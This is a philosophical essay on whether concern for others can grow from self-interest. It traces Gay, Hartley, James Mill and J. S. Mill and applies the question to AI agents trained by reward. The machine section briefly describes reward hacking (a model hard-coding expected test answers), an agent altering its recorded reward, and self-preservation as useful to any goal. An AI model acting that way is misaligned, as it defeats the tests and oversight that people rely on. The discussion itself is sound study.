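# Can Concern for Others Be Built on Self-Interest? Mill's Account, Its Critics and the Training of Artificial Agents

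## What it means to build concern for others on self-interest

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people ever care about someone else for that person's sake and, if they do, whether such care can grow out of self-interest. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, thought it could. He held that people are strongly selfish from the start but acquire their moral feelings during their upbringing. The same question now comes up about artificial agents, because engineers teach many of them by reward and approval, much as parents teach a child to share.

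Nora is such a child. At four she hands over her toys because she likes the praise her parents give her for it, and without the praise she would keep them. A year later, she is alone in a room with a younger boy, with no adult near enough to see or hear, and she gives him her train. She might now want the boy to enjoy it, or want the pleasant feeling of having been good, or she might want little beyond doing what she always does. Her behavior would look the same in each case.

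### What a motive is for

At four Nora has an *instrumental motive* for sharing: she wants to share only because she expects sharing to bring something else. An *ultimate motive* is a desire for something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the difference by way of practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together give rise to a further desire. Someone who wants an espresso, and who believes that the bar on Main Street serves the best one, comes to want to go to Main Street. Nora wants praise, believes that sharing earns it, and so comes to want to share. Such chains have to begin somewhere, or they would run in a circle or back for ever, and the desires they begin from are the ultimate ones. (Praise may not be where Nora's chain begins. Perhaps she wants it for the warm feeling it gives her.)

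*Psychological egoism* is the claim that every ultimate motive is for some benefit to oneself. *Psychological hedonism* is the form of egoism on which the only ultimate motives are to gain pleasure and avoid pain for oneself. An egoist will suppose that Nora at five still wants something for herself, perhaps a favour in return. A hedonist will suppose that she wants a pleasant glow or relief from guilt. Neither has to call her selfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* points out that a wish for a well-earned nap that harms nobody concerns one's own benefit but is not selfish.

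The egoist also cannot argue that Nora acted from self-interest because she did what she wanted to do. Everyone who acts on purpose acts on some desire of their own, so if that were enough for self-interest, egoism would be trivially true. It would also follow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* points out, that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others is exactly as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto it. Whether an act is self-interested depends on what the desire is for, not on who has it.

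*Concern for others*, which many writers call altruism or benevolence, is an ultimate motive directed at another's good. Nora has it at five if she wants the boy to enjoy himself, and not merely as a means to something else. She may want praise as well. Egoism is the claim that all ultimate motives are self-interested, so one real instance of concern refutes it, even if self-interested motives are also present. But egoism could be false without altruism being true. Nora might have come to want to keep the rule about sharing simply because it is the rule, and that desire is neither for her own benefit nor for the boy's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the desire to do one's moral duty.

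"Altruism" is also used more loosely for any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism gives the example of mother bears that risk their lives for their cubs. Nora was an altruist in that sense at four, so the looser use doesn't help us understand her case.

*Sympathy* is feeling pleasure or pain at the pleasure or pain of another. Suppose the boy cries and Nora feels wretched. Handing over the train would end that feeling, but leaving the room might too. A hedonist can accept that Nora feels sympathy and still hold that she gives up the train for her own relief. Concern for others may arise through sympathy, but a person can feel sympathy without being motivated by concern.

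### Where a motive came from and what keeps it going

Saying that Nora's concern for others is built on self-interest can mean that it began in self-interest, or that it still depends on self-interest and would end if sharing no longer benefited her. The claim about origin could be true of her without the claim about dependence, and vice versa.

A *genetic account* explains a motive by how it arose, whether or not genes are involved. One such account relies on *association*, the process by which ideas or feelings that occur together come to evoke each other. Nora has been praised for sharing so often that seeing another child with her toy may bring back some of the pleasure of praise, even with no parent in the room. A related idea is *internalisation*, in which something within the child comes to sustain a behaviour that outside reward or approval sustained before. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's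 *Value Internalization* (2024) makes this concrete with a learner that builds a model of its caregiver's rewards and uses it to guide its behaviour once the caregiver's own rewards subside.

None of this settles what Nora wants at five. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James. A steamship burns coal all the way across the ocean, and the coal is a cause of the voyage but not its purpose. Similarly, infants may start with only self-regarding desires and come to want other things because those things once served these desires, but they can still end up wanting the other things for their own sakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, an egoist who accepts this history must also show that the new desires do not last long once they are no longer connected to the person's own welfare.

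A history like Nora's can end in several ways. She may only have become cleverer at seeking her own benefit. Her kindness is then disguised self-interest, and she may not know this herself, since egoists do not claim that people are aware of their ultimate motives.

Or she may have acquired an independent motive, a concern for other children that began with praise but no longer depends on it. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, call this kind of desire "non-classical" altruism, because it is a desire for another's good that came from a learning process that served the learner. They think it is somewhat tainted by egoism but is still altruism. However, the label also covers purely instrumental desires to help, so it does not distinguish whether Nora cares about other children or helps them only for her own benefit.

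A motive may also be real and yet fade without support, a possibility that the debate between egoists and their critics tends to neglect. Nora may want the boy to be happy for his sake, yet lose that desire over the following year if no one ever again approves of it. Similarly, a person who forgets her French after a decade without speaking it did once speak French. The philosopher Michael Slote, whose 1964 discussion the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, described a theory of learning on which altruistic desires die out when the basic rewards behind them stop, and are therefore merely instrumental to selfish ones. That conclusion does not follow, because a desire can depend on reward to survive without being a desire for reward.

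### Taking the praise away

One obvious test, the *removal test*, is to take away the reward, the approval or the observer and see whether the helpful behaviour continues. Nora's afternoon with the boy is a rough version of this test, because what matters is what she believes. If she expects the boy to tell her mother, the prospect of praise has not been removed.

If Nora's motive is instrumental, she should stop sharing at about the time she realises that it no longer brings praise, because she wanted to share only as long as she believed it did. A real motive that needs support should outlast that realisation and then weaken, while an independent one should persist. An observer cannot tell a lasting motive from a fading one in a single afternoon. Even longer observation leaves room for doubt, since a child who stops sharing after six months may have been slow to notice that the praise had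 ended.

If Nora keeps sharing, that does not prove concern either. She may share out of habit, in which case she will probably hand the train to a boy even if he has no use for it or would much rather have the bear. Or an inner reward may have replaced the outer one. In an anecdote that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Abraham Lincoln is arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he breaks off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion takes this for a counterexample, but Lincoln replies that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. By his own account his reward was internal, so an experimenter could not remove it by leaving the room. Nora's parents may similarly have taught her to feel a little pleased when she shares and uneasy when she does not.

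We can learn more about Nora's motive by asking whether she would be just as content if another child gave the boy a train. She should be if she wants him to have fun, but not if she wants the pleasure of giving. We can also ask whether she would accept a distraction that rid her of the pang but left him with nothing. Her answers would be evidence but not proof, because she can enjoy giving and also want him to be happy. People usually take pleasure in getting what they wanted, and this does not show that they wanted it for the sake of the pleasure.

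### How reward trains a machine

*Reinforcement learning* is a way of training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. In each state, the agent takes one of the available actions and moves to a new state. It also receives a *reward*, which is only a number that the training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. A robot that tidies a room might get 1 each time a piece of rubbish lands in the bin and 0 otherwise. After each success, the learning algorithm adjusts the program so that the actions that led to it become more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, the robot has a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that collects a good deal of reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the standard aim as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. An action that brings no reward now can therefore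 be worth taking for what it leads to.

Many algorithms work by learning predictions. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The cheese is better than the mouse expected, and the mouse updates its predictions based on the difference. From then on, it expects something good when it hears the sound.

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, when they learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two prominent forms. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the outputs that fit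 their preferences. No one can judge millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, the *reward model*, on a sample of the judgements to predict which behaviour people would approve. Its output then serves as the reward.

Such a device will sometimes be wrong. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Nora would be reward hacking if she gave away only her broken toys, or took the train back as soon as her mother turned away. A programming model does it when it writes the expected test answers into its code instead of writing code that computes them.

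### Whether the machine is self-interested

The robot's reward is a number, and the mathematics is the same whether that number represents the robot's good, a person's good or the tidiness of a room. Anyone who chooses one of these interpretations therefore has to defend it. Textbooks encourage us to say that the robot wants its reward, which would make its tidying a means to something for itself, like Nora's sharing at four. Knoks and Slavkovik also let the reward represent the agent's self-interest at one point, though only for illustration, and then represent morality by a separate reward function with the same structure.

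A full defence would have to show that the machine has motives, that its ultimate aim is reward, and that getting reward benefits it. The last point is easy to overlook, but a system could pursue a high reward score without having any welfare.

Sripada holds in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that an agent seeks for its own sake whatever its reward function favours, and that a designer or biology fixes this function in advance. On this view, an agent whose function favours cheese over grapes cannot knowingly and competently choose the grapes. Such an agent need not be self-interested, because a designer could write a function that favours a child's welfare. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closer to the egoist picture when it compares an agent to a bear that does a trick to get a fish. A clever agent that cared about reward itself,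 and could change the reward recorded in its memory, would no longer need to do the task that earns it. But this argument assumes that the agent cares about reward, and it is disputed whether training produces such an agent.

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training an agent with reward does not generally make it want reward. Reward strengthens whatever went on in the agent just before the reward arrived. In a robot that has just put rubbish in a bin, that would be recognising and carrying rubbish, and the robot need not have thought about reward at all. Turner proposed that a true "reward optimizer" would reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. (Nora would have to choose between being praised while the boy gets nothing and seeing the boy happy but getting no praise.) Turner has since partly revised his view, because language models have already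 learned the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts after all. In a later essay, he still denies that reward hacking shows a desire for reward, since a model that fakes its test answers has completed the task in an unintended way and may not want the reward itself.

De Font-Reaulx's account of reward may help explain why the two sides talk past each other. The word "reward" covers both the signal an agent learns from and the thing it aims at. These can differ, just as signals from the retina tell us how far away a tree is without being what we see. The reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that maximising total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes, seems to join the two again. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) try to specify the conditions under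 which it is true. Where those conditions hold, one can write a goal down as a reward, but it does not follow that an agent trained on that reward will have the goal, still less that the goal is its own benefit.

Self-protective behaviour is also weak evidence of self-interest. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes, staying in operation is useful for almost any final goal, so even a robot devoted wholly to someone else's welfare would have reason to keep itself running. The removal test also needs adapting for machines. Training changes a program's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Once those are fixed, withholding the reward changes nothing, so the program passes trivially. A more informative test would let the program keep learning without the reward, or give it good grounds to believe that nobody is checking.

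## The associationist theory before Mill: Gay, Hartley and James Mill

At four, Nora wanted to share because sharing brought praise. Between 1731 and 1829, three British writers, John Gay, David Hartley and James Mill, tried to explain how a desire like hers could become independent of its original purpose. All three relied on association, but they differed on where the process leads and what keeps it from going wrong.

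### Gay and the miser

John Gay taught briefly at Cambridge and then spent most of his life as a country pastor (Schneewind, *John Gay*, 2012). Philosophers remember him for one essay, the "Dissertation concerning the Fundamental Principle of Virtue or Morality", published in 1731 as the preface to a translation of another author's book on the problem of evil.

Gay wanted to explain why people approve of kind acts without first working out what they stand to gain. Francis Hutcheson had concluded that we are born with a moral sense, but Gay thought self-interest and association were enough. On his account, a person first notices that something serves her happiness, and so she takes pleasure in it. After enough repetition, she can't think of the thing without the pleasure coming to mind too. She then stops thinking of her original reason, but the pleasure stays, even if the thing no longer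 does her any good.

His example was the miser, since nobody is born loving money. A young man sees what money can buy, so he is pleased to have some. Because it pleases him, he wants more, works for it, enjoys getting it and then wants to keep it. At first he could explain that he wants money because it buys things that make him happy. After some years he stops thinking about those things and connects money directly with happiness. He may then sit in the cold to save the price of coal, even though he first wanted money partly to keep warm.

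We can explain the miser's love of money without supposing an instinct for it, even though it looks just like an inborn passion. The love is strong, it involves no calculation, and he may be unable to say what the money is for. So if people love virtue in the same unreflecting way, that doesn't show that they were born loving it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from how a motive feels that it is innate, but it shows only that benevolence could arise by association, not that it does.

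In benevolence, other people's happiness takes the place of money. Others can help or harm us, and they are more likely to help if we have done them good. According to *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, Gay held that we acquire benevolent motives by associating our own happiness with that of others, and that we come to approve of benevolence when we recognise how inseparable our happiness is from the general happiness. The article also calls him the first utilitarian, because he made universal happiness the aim of moral action. He therefore had to explain how people who start out wanting their own happiness could come to pursue everyone's.

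Gay assumed that people want to be happy, can reason about how to become happy, and associate ideas with one another. He did not assume any inborn liking for other people.

### Hartley's seven kinds of pleasure

Hartley, a physician, credited Gay with suggesting that association could account for all our mental pleasures and pains. In *Observations on Man* (1749), he developed this suggestion into a theory of the whole mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* explains that he used "association" both for a process in the nerves and brain that produces ideas and for the way perceptions, thoughts and emotions link up, fuse or break apart.

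Hartley thought that a feeling can pass from one thing to another in small steps and change its character on the way. One of his examples is a frightened child who raises a hand to ward off a blow. The child's fear spreads from the blow to the signs that a beating is coming, and he eventually becomes an adult who raises his hand in anger to strike a helpless child. Gay's miser transfers the same pleasure from one thing to the next, but Hartley's child starts with fear and ends with anger. If Hartley is right, a motive need not resemble the feelings it grew out of.

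Hartley sorted pleasures and pains into seven classes. The first, *sensation*, covers bodily pleasures and pains. *Imagination* adds pleasure in objects and in representations of them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a child who likes looking into ponds and later cares more about studying a big book of pond life than about seeing another pond. *Ambition* adds the pleasure of other people's attention and good opinion, such as the praise the child gets for naming the creatures. Nora at four belongs in this class. *Self-interest*, in what Hartley called its "gross" form, keeps the demands of imagination and ambition in order.

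With *sympathy*, the well-being of others becomes a source of pleasure and pain. *Theopathy*, apparently Hartley's own word, covers feelings about God, including the sense that God cares for us or disapproves of us. The *moral sense*, which comes last, is a person's conscience and monitors sympathy and theopathy. Hartley considered it "the sum total of all the rest", not a separate faculty present from birth. He thought this gave it its authority, because in conscience the whole of a person's nature acts against any part that conflicts with it.

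Self-interest comes fourth in this list, after the love of praise. On this ordering, a baby who wants milk is not yet self-interested, because she has no idea of her own good as a whole and makes no plans for it. Hartley therefore starts from bodily pleasure and pain, which is less than what we usually mean by selfishness.

Each new class also changes the earlier ones, a process Hartley called "new-modelling". Just as someone who knows more about ponds sees more in a pond, a person who has come to feel sympathy revises her idea of her own interest. Her self-interest then takes a "refined" form that includes the pleasures of sympathy. A "rational" form of self-interest corresponds to theopathy. The encyclopedia describes self-interest as the potential pivot from egoism to altruism.

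Hartley believed that the whole process tends towards love of others and of God. Someone who lives for ambition finds that it brings discontent as well as satisfaction, and that more ambition does not cure the discontent. She turns to a more calculating pursuit of her own interest, and the difficulties of that pursuit may push her towards sympathy. Hartley called the final change the "annihilation of self". He also believed in "counter-associations", which loosen old connections. He thought that dreams do this, and that without them some accidental connections would become permanent, which would be madness. Since he took God to be the cause of all things, he expected everyone to reach the love of others and of God eventually, if not in this life then after it.

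Without that religious premise the argument is much weaker. Frustration may well explain why someone gives up on ambition, but she might turn to drink or a hobby instead of to other people. Hartley himself described many people who did not become benevolent. He found vanity and envy in eminent professors of the sciences, and even of divinity. He thought that a person who imagines himself full of love for God can become a persecutor. He also wrote of "disinterested cruelty", a pleasure in others' suffering that, like benevolence, can come to exist without any benefit to oneself.

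Apart from God's design, Hartley assumed that little was innate. In his account, we begin with simple sensations, automatic movements and a nervous system in which associations form. He even thought his theory implied that matter capable of the simplest sensations might develop all the intelligence of the human mind.

### James Mill on family and companions

James Mill is now known mainly as an ally of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and as John Stuart Mill's father, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*. His *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind* (1829) has none of Hartley's theology and covers particular attachments in far more detail.

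He distinguished three states that people treat as one in ordinary language. An *affection* is the idea of something joined to the idea of the pleasures it causes. A *motive* adds the thought of an act of one's own that would bring that thing about. A *disposition* is a readiness, formed by habit, to act on the motive. If the thought of the younger boy smiling pleases Nora, she has an affection. It becomes a motive when she also thinks of handing him the train as the way to make him smile.

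In *Kindness*, a short section of the *Analysis*, James Mill explains why another person's feelings affect us. He begins from the claim that "we never feel any pains and pleasures but our own". Nora has never felt the boy's pain, so her idea of it can only be the idea of pain she has felt herself, joined to the idea of him. Ideas of our own pain are painful, so the thought of his is painful too. John Stuart Mill corrected this account in a note to his 1869 edition of the book. He agreed that Nora's distress is her own, but denied that she must be thinking of herself when she feels it. She may go straight from noticing the boy's tears to thinking of how to stop them.

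This alone doesn't explain why we care more about some people than others when we can imagine the feelings of both. James Mill explains why in *Family*, taking a father's love for his child as his main case. The more we attend to someone's pains and pleasures, the more strongly they call up our own, and a father has to give his child a great deal of attention. Children also show their feelings vividly. The father expects much of his own future happiness or misery to come from what his child does, so he sees the child almost as another self. Because the child depends on him completely, its pleasures result from his own acts, and he enjoys this sense of power.

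He also becomes fond of the child by doing things for it. James Mill thought that people come to love whatever they have often benefited, even an animal, because they often think of it along with the pleasure of their own kind acts. If he was right, Nora might grow fond of the boy because she keeps giving him things, even if she started for praise.

James Mill offered evidence that a parent's love is entirely acquired. A man whose wife has a child by another man loves it as his own if he does not suspect her infidelity. Good men who take in orphans come to feel a parent's affection for them. Fathers of illegitimate children mostly feel no such affection, and support them only because the law or public opinion requires it. Affection also tends to be weak among very poor fathers, who have little time to spend with their children and can do little to relieve their suffering, and among very rich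 fathers, who leave their children's care to others.

If these reports are accurate, being a child's biological father is neither necessary nor sufficient for loving it. But James Mill cited no records and only called the facts notorious. Even accurate reports would not show that the love consists only of associated pleasures, because people might have an inborn tendency to love any child they look after. That tendency would explain the devoted guardian and the indifferent absent father equally well.

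Brothers and sisters enjoy and suffer things together, so each learns to connect the other's feelings with their own. If they are well brought up, they also do each other favours. James Mill thought these were most of the ingredients of friendship. In a happy marriage the partners share their interests as well, and sometimes one cannot bear to live without the other. James Mill explained such devotion in the same way as he explained the miser, as valuing the means more than the end.

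### From companions to strangers

None of this gives Nora a reason to be fair to someone she has never met. James Mill explains fairness to strangers in *The Acts of Our Fellow-Creatures*. He starts from the fact that most of what we enjoy depends on how other people act. We cannot buy or command much of the justice and kindness we need from them. We can encourage it by being just and kind in return, but we can do this for only a few people. Praise takes little effort and can reach everyone. It also identifies the person praised as someone others should favour.

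In a later work, the *Fragment on Mackintosh*, he added that people have no special need to encourage acts the agent already has an interest in performing. They call an act moral when they want others to do it and those others would otherwise lack sufficient reason to. Praise, blame, reward and punishment supply the missing reason.

Children encounter this system before they can reflect on it. Nora's parents praise sharing in general, and they praise her when she shares. She hears other adults praise it too, both to children and to one another, so nothing interrupts the association. Eventually the idea of sharing makes her think of praise, whoever is receiving the toy. The motive can therefore extend to strangers, even though she has no history with them and expects nothing from them.

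The pleasure can also outlast any prospect of actual praise. People work for fame after death, which they will never enjoy. And some people care more about deserving praise than about getting it, a fact that James Mill thought Adam Smith had described well but not explained. In his view, the association between good acts and praise grows so strong that the thought of deserving praise pleases us more than praise does. (He also held that moral feelings survive when we discover what they are made of.)

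James Mill and his son John Stuart Mill disagreed about why people want posthumous fame. James Mill thought that someone who wants it momentarily believes he will benefit from it, much as a man who doesn't believe in ghosts may still feel terror in a churchyard at midnight. John Stuart Mill saw no evidence of such a belief. He thought that praise had become pleasant in itself, and that it stayed pleasant even when the person knew it would lead to nothing further. This account improves on Gay's appeal to forgetting, because Nora may remember that she began sharing for praise and still enjoy sharing without it.

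James Mill's list of what is innate was as short as Gay's. It contained only the capacity for pleasure and pain and the tendency of ideas to associate, so even parental love was not innate. He considered concern for mankind in general the most artificial feeling of all. He thought the idea of mankind was too vague to stir most people, who sympathise with their family or class instead, and that only a philosophical education gives it any force.

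### Misers and benefactors

Association seems equally able to produce a miser and a benefactor. Each begins by wanting pleasure, connects it with something that brings it, and ends by valuing that thing for its own sake. James Mill describes two men who both enjoy being ahead of others. One has learned to connect that pleasure with improving his own position and works hard, while the other connects it with dragging his rivals down and is envious. Something besides association must explain the difference within each pair.

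James Mill's answer was education, but he complained that most people praise and blame very badly. His son pointed out that if a false opinion leads people to praise an act that does no real good, a child can come to love that act as disinterestedly as if it deserved the praise. If Nora's parents had praised her for keeping younger children away from her toys, she might now enjoy doing so for its own sake. So a good outcome depends on educators already praising the right things.

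James Mill could reply that people praise what benefits them, so praise will mostly go to beneficial acts. But praise then follows the interests of whoever gives it. He himself observed that members of a ruling class sympathise with hardly anyone outside it, and that what they call patriotism is an attachment to their own class. The powerful also have less need of anyone's good opinion. An essay published by Liberty Fund explains that he thought a man raised high above others can obtain their services however he behaves, so one of the main pressures to be kind is weak for him.

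The psychologist Alexander Bain, in his notes to the 1869 edition, doubted that kindness is rewarded reliably enough for people to come to love it. Outside legal bargains and small courtesies, people seldom feel sure of a fair return for what they give, so the association between kindness and reward should be too weak to account for all the disinterested conduct we see. Bain also argued that if justice and kindness grow out of self-interest in the same way as prudence does, the most prudent people should be the most just and kind, but he thought the reverse was often true. He cited the pity we feel for enemies and criminals even when punishing them would protect us, and gifts so lavish that they ruin the giver and harm the recipient. *Psychology*, a later critical chapter on James Mill, argues similarly that his own lifelong devotion to public causes is hard to explain by a cluster of ideas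 and associations.

These examples are less damaging to James Mill than they look. He only had to say that kind people had learned to connect pleasure with kindness, perhaps through praise, not that they had once been especially prudent. Bain also mentions the heroism of common soldiers with little education, but soldiers constantly hear courage praised. Bain's stronger evidence is that the sight of suffering seems to move children to pity, however little anyone has taught them about their own interests. But he reported this as a general observation and gave no details.

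Bain concluded that people have a tendency, independent of their own interest, to relieve misery when they see it. John Stuart Mill accepted this, though he thought the tendency greatly needed strengthening by association. Bain also held that rivalry and the love of power often extinguish sympathy, and that the love of power can even make people delight in another person's pain. An inborn source of sympathy would help explain why benefactors exist, but not why one child who has it becomes a benefactor and another a miser.

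## John Stuart Mill's account of how people come to care about others

John Stuart Mill's father taught him, and at three he was learning Greek and arithmetic, as Crisp recounts in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). He grew up with the theory of association and kept most of it. But he came to think that association could not make people reliably kind unless it built on some natural feeling, and that much depends on whether a person lives among equals. His father had not explained why some people become misers and others benefactors, and both ideas bear on that question.

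### The argument from life among equals

Mill gave his account in the third chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), a defence of the view that actions are right insofar as they promote happiness. Most people already feel that they must not rob or murder, but someone may still ask why he should promote the general happiness when his own happiness lies in something else. Mill treated this as a question about *sanctions*, the sources of pleasure and pain that move people to obey a moral standard. His answer can be set out in seven steps.

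1. Outer and inner sanctions make people keep to a moral standard. The outer ones are the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure, from other people or from God, together with any sympathy or love we have for them. The inner one is conscience, a pain that comes with breaking a duty and that can be so strong that a person shrinks from the act as impossible.
2. People acquire their moral feelings, but these feelings are natural all the same. People also have to learn to speak, to reason, to build cities and to farm the land. Like those abilities, moral feeling springs up a little by itself and grows a great deal with cultivation.
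3. Education could attach such feelings to almost anything, but reflection tends to dissolve attachments that are wholly artificial. Concern for the general happiness therefore needs a strong natural feeling to support it. Mill finds one in people's desire to be in unity with their fellow creatures.
4. Equals can live together only on the understanding that everyone's interests count equally. Everybody except an absolute monarch has equals, so everybody has to live on these terms with someone. People grow up unable to imagine disregarding others altogether.
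5. People also cooperate. While they do, they share an aim, and each feels for the time being that the interests of the others are his own.
6. Everyone gains when other people have such feelings, even a person who has none himself. So people encourage these feelings in one another, and education and public opinion strengthen what may begin as a very small germ.
7. Political progress removes the legal inequalities that allow some people to ignore the happiness of others. It comes to seem more and more natural to be someone who "of course" pays regard to others. Those who have the feeling do not experience it as something society has forced on them, and they think they would be worse off without it. Mill calls this conviction the ultimate sanction of utilitarian morality.

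Having to live with equals would not by itself make Nora care about anyone. If she snatches toys at nursery, the other children stop playing with her, so she learns to notice what they want, for much the same reason that a sailor notices the wind. Mill makes an uncomfortably similar comparison when he writes that a person comes to attend to the good of others "like any of the physical conditions of our existence". He also hedges at the crucial point. He thinks that as social ties grow stronger, people identify their feelings more and more with the good of others, or at least with "practical consideration for it", which an egoist would expect from any sensible person.

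Cooperation takes Nora further towards caring about others. If she and the boy are building a den out of blankets, she wants him to find the clothes pegs, is pleased when he does, and shares his annoyance when the roof falls in. But Mill claims only that this feeling lasts as long as the work does, and the children's shared interest is in the den. Burglars opening a safe together can share an interest in the same way without caring about each other. For Nora to care afterwards whether the boy is cold, something has to extend her interest from the task to him. Repeated cooperation might do this by linking other people's success with her own pleasure. Or she might already have had some feeling for people, which the work brought out.

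Mill relied on both, and he called the feeling that is already there the desire for unity. He writes that someone who has developed it at all cannot see other people as rivals who must fail if she is to succeed. Even if she rejects most of what they believe, she needs to think that she is promoting what they really want, which is their own good. This is more than a fondness for being with others, which L. A. Paul calls sociability and distinguishes from sympathy in *The Worm at the Root of the Passions* (1998), an article on Mill and poetry. But a desire for unity need not make anyone kind. A child who wants to be at one with her friends may help them, or she may just copy them, even when they torment somebody.

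Mill is also unclear about how strong this desire is. He calls it a powerful principle in human nature, but at the end of the chapter he admits that in most people the social feeling is much weaker than their selfish feelings and is often missing. That helps to explain why he imagined schools, institutions and public opinion teaching it from infancy, as they had once taught religion. He thought that Auguste Comte, the French founder of sociology, had shown that a "religion" of service to humanity was possible. He worried that its influence might become so strong that it interfered with freedom and individuality.

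Mill thought that people who live together must consult one another's interests, except when they are master and slave. A master can get what he wants from a slave by force, so he need not find out what the slave wants. He may still be scrupulous with other slave-owners, because they are his equals. On this account, people are under pressure to consider others about as much as those others have the power to insist on it. This is why Mill thought that removing legal privileges would improve people's feelings as well as their laws. In *Nature*, an essay on whether we ought to take nature as our guide, he adds that people born to power, who seldom meet resistance, are bad at controlling themselves even for their own benefit.

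The exception also shows that life among equals cannot explain all concern for others. Babies cannot insist on anything, yet most parents look after theirs devotedly. When one side is much weaker, any concern the stronger side feels must have another source. Mill's account therefore depends more on natural sympathy than his emphasis on equality suggests.

### How virtue becomes part of happiness

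In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill tries to show that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake. Virtue looks like a counterexample, because some people want to be honest or generous without asking what they will get out of it. Mill agrees that these people want virtue for its own sake rather than as a means to happiness, but argues that it has become a part of their happiness.

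Mill thought happiness was made up of many things, such as music and health. The pleasure a music lover takes in listening is part of their happiness, not a means to it. Other things start out only as means to happiness and later become parts of it, as money does for the miser and as power and fame can for other people.

People come to love virtue in the same way. Mill held that they originally wanted it only because it led to pleasure and, above all, protected them from pain. After enough association, they enjoy the thought of having it and suffer at the thought of lacking it. Nora shared for praise at four. If Mill is right, by ten she may be glad when she has been generous and ashamed when she hasn't, and she would not consider a life happy if she were rich and admired but mean. Mill thought this was good for everyone else, because the love of money, power or fame often makes people dangerous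 to those around them, while nothing makes them so great a blessing to others as the love of virtue.

But a love of virtue is not quite the same as concern for others. Mill wanted people to love virtue even when it brings none of the good that makes it count as virtue. Someone who keeps a promise that no longer matters to anyone may be acting on this love, and she isn't trying to benefit anybody. Similarly, Nora could be devoted to being generous but take little interest in the boy.

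Scholars also disagree about what a lover of virtue wants. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that if happiness is pleasant feeling, and money is part of the miser's happiness, then the actual coins must be part of his feelings, which is absurd. Crisp avoids this problem by supposing that Mill spoke loosely and meant that the miser wants the enjoyable experience of having money, and the generous person wants the enjoyable experience of being generous. This reading preserves Mill's conclusion that people desire only happiness, but it makes Nora's generosity at ten look like a desire for a pleasant feeling. If so, she should be disappointed to learn that another child has already given the boy a train.

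Mill based his case on the claim that anyone who observes her own mind carefully will find that desiring a thing for itself and finding the thought of it pleasant are the same fact. This could be true even if no one were an egoist. Nora wants to make the boy smile because the thought of him smiling pleases her, but she still wants the smile itself, not the pleasure of thinking about it. Crisp accepts that Mill's claim about how desires arise does not show that pleasure is all we desire. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick drew a related distinction between hunger and a desire for the pleasure of eating.

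### Acting from habit

Mill expected critics to object that a person of settled good character acts without any thought of pleasure, and keeps acting when the pleasure has faded or the pains outweigh it. He agreed, and explained it by distinguishing the will, which is active, from desire, which is a passive state of feeling. He thought the will grows out of desire but can later continue without it, through habit. People may then desire a thing only because they are in the habit of willing it.

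A nurse who chose her work because she enjoyed helping patients may, after an exhausting year, get no pleasure from it and still be just as careful. She would pass the removal test even if an experimenter could take away her inner reward along with the outer ones. But a smoker who keeps smoking after he has stopped enjoying cigarettes would pass it too. Mill noted that people with harmful habits often act against their own considered preference. A person of confirmed virtue also acts from habit, but in line with a purpose that she holds to the rest of the time.

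Mill valued such habits only for their usefulness. Other people need to be able to depend on us, and he thought pleasant and painful associations were too unsteady to rely on. But he did not think moral training could start with habit, because someone whose will to do right is still weak must first want to do right. He thought the only way to make her want this was to make her think of doing right as pleasant or of failing to do it as painful.

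Because of this view of the will, Crisp denies that Mill was a psychological hedonist in the usual sense. In Crisp's reading, Mill held that people *desire* only their own pleasure but can act without desire. A hero who gives up his whole happiness for others, in a society that has not made such sacrifice attractive to him, must therefore be acting from a habit of will. This explanation is a little strained, because a soldier who throws himself on a grenade has not done it before. The habit would have to be a general one of putting his comrades first.

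Mill had already suggested another way people can act without pursuing pleasure. In 1833 he published anonymous remarks on Bentham, which Priestley discusses in his introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion* (1985). Bentham believed that the pains and pleasures we foresee determine all our acts. Mill answered that a virtuous man recoils from a crime because the thought of committing it is painful, and that he feels this pain before he acts or weighs any consequences. Mill also thought that a man who stops to deliberate is in danger of giving in.

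### Mental chemistry

Mill's account requires that a motive can become unlike the motives it came from. He had tried to explain how this could happen in *A System of Logic* (1843), his book on reasoning and scientific method. He accepted the basic laws of association largely as his father had stated them, but he distinguished two ways in which associated ideas combine.

In some combinations of ideas, we can still find the parts. Our idea of an orange consists of ideas of its colour, shape, taste and smell, and we notice each of them if we pay attention. In other combinations, the parts fuse. If the seven colours of the spectrum pass before the eye quickly enough, we see white. Mill said that the colours *generate* white but white does not *consist* of them, and nobody could find them in it by looking harder. He called the equivalent process in the mind "mental chemistry". One of his examples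 was seeing an object's shape, which seems simple but which he believed could not have arisen without many ideas from the other senses.

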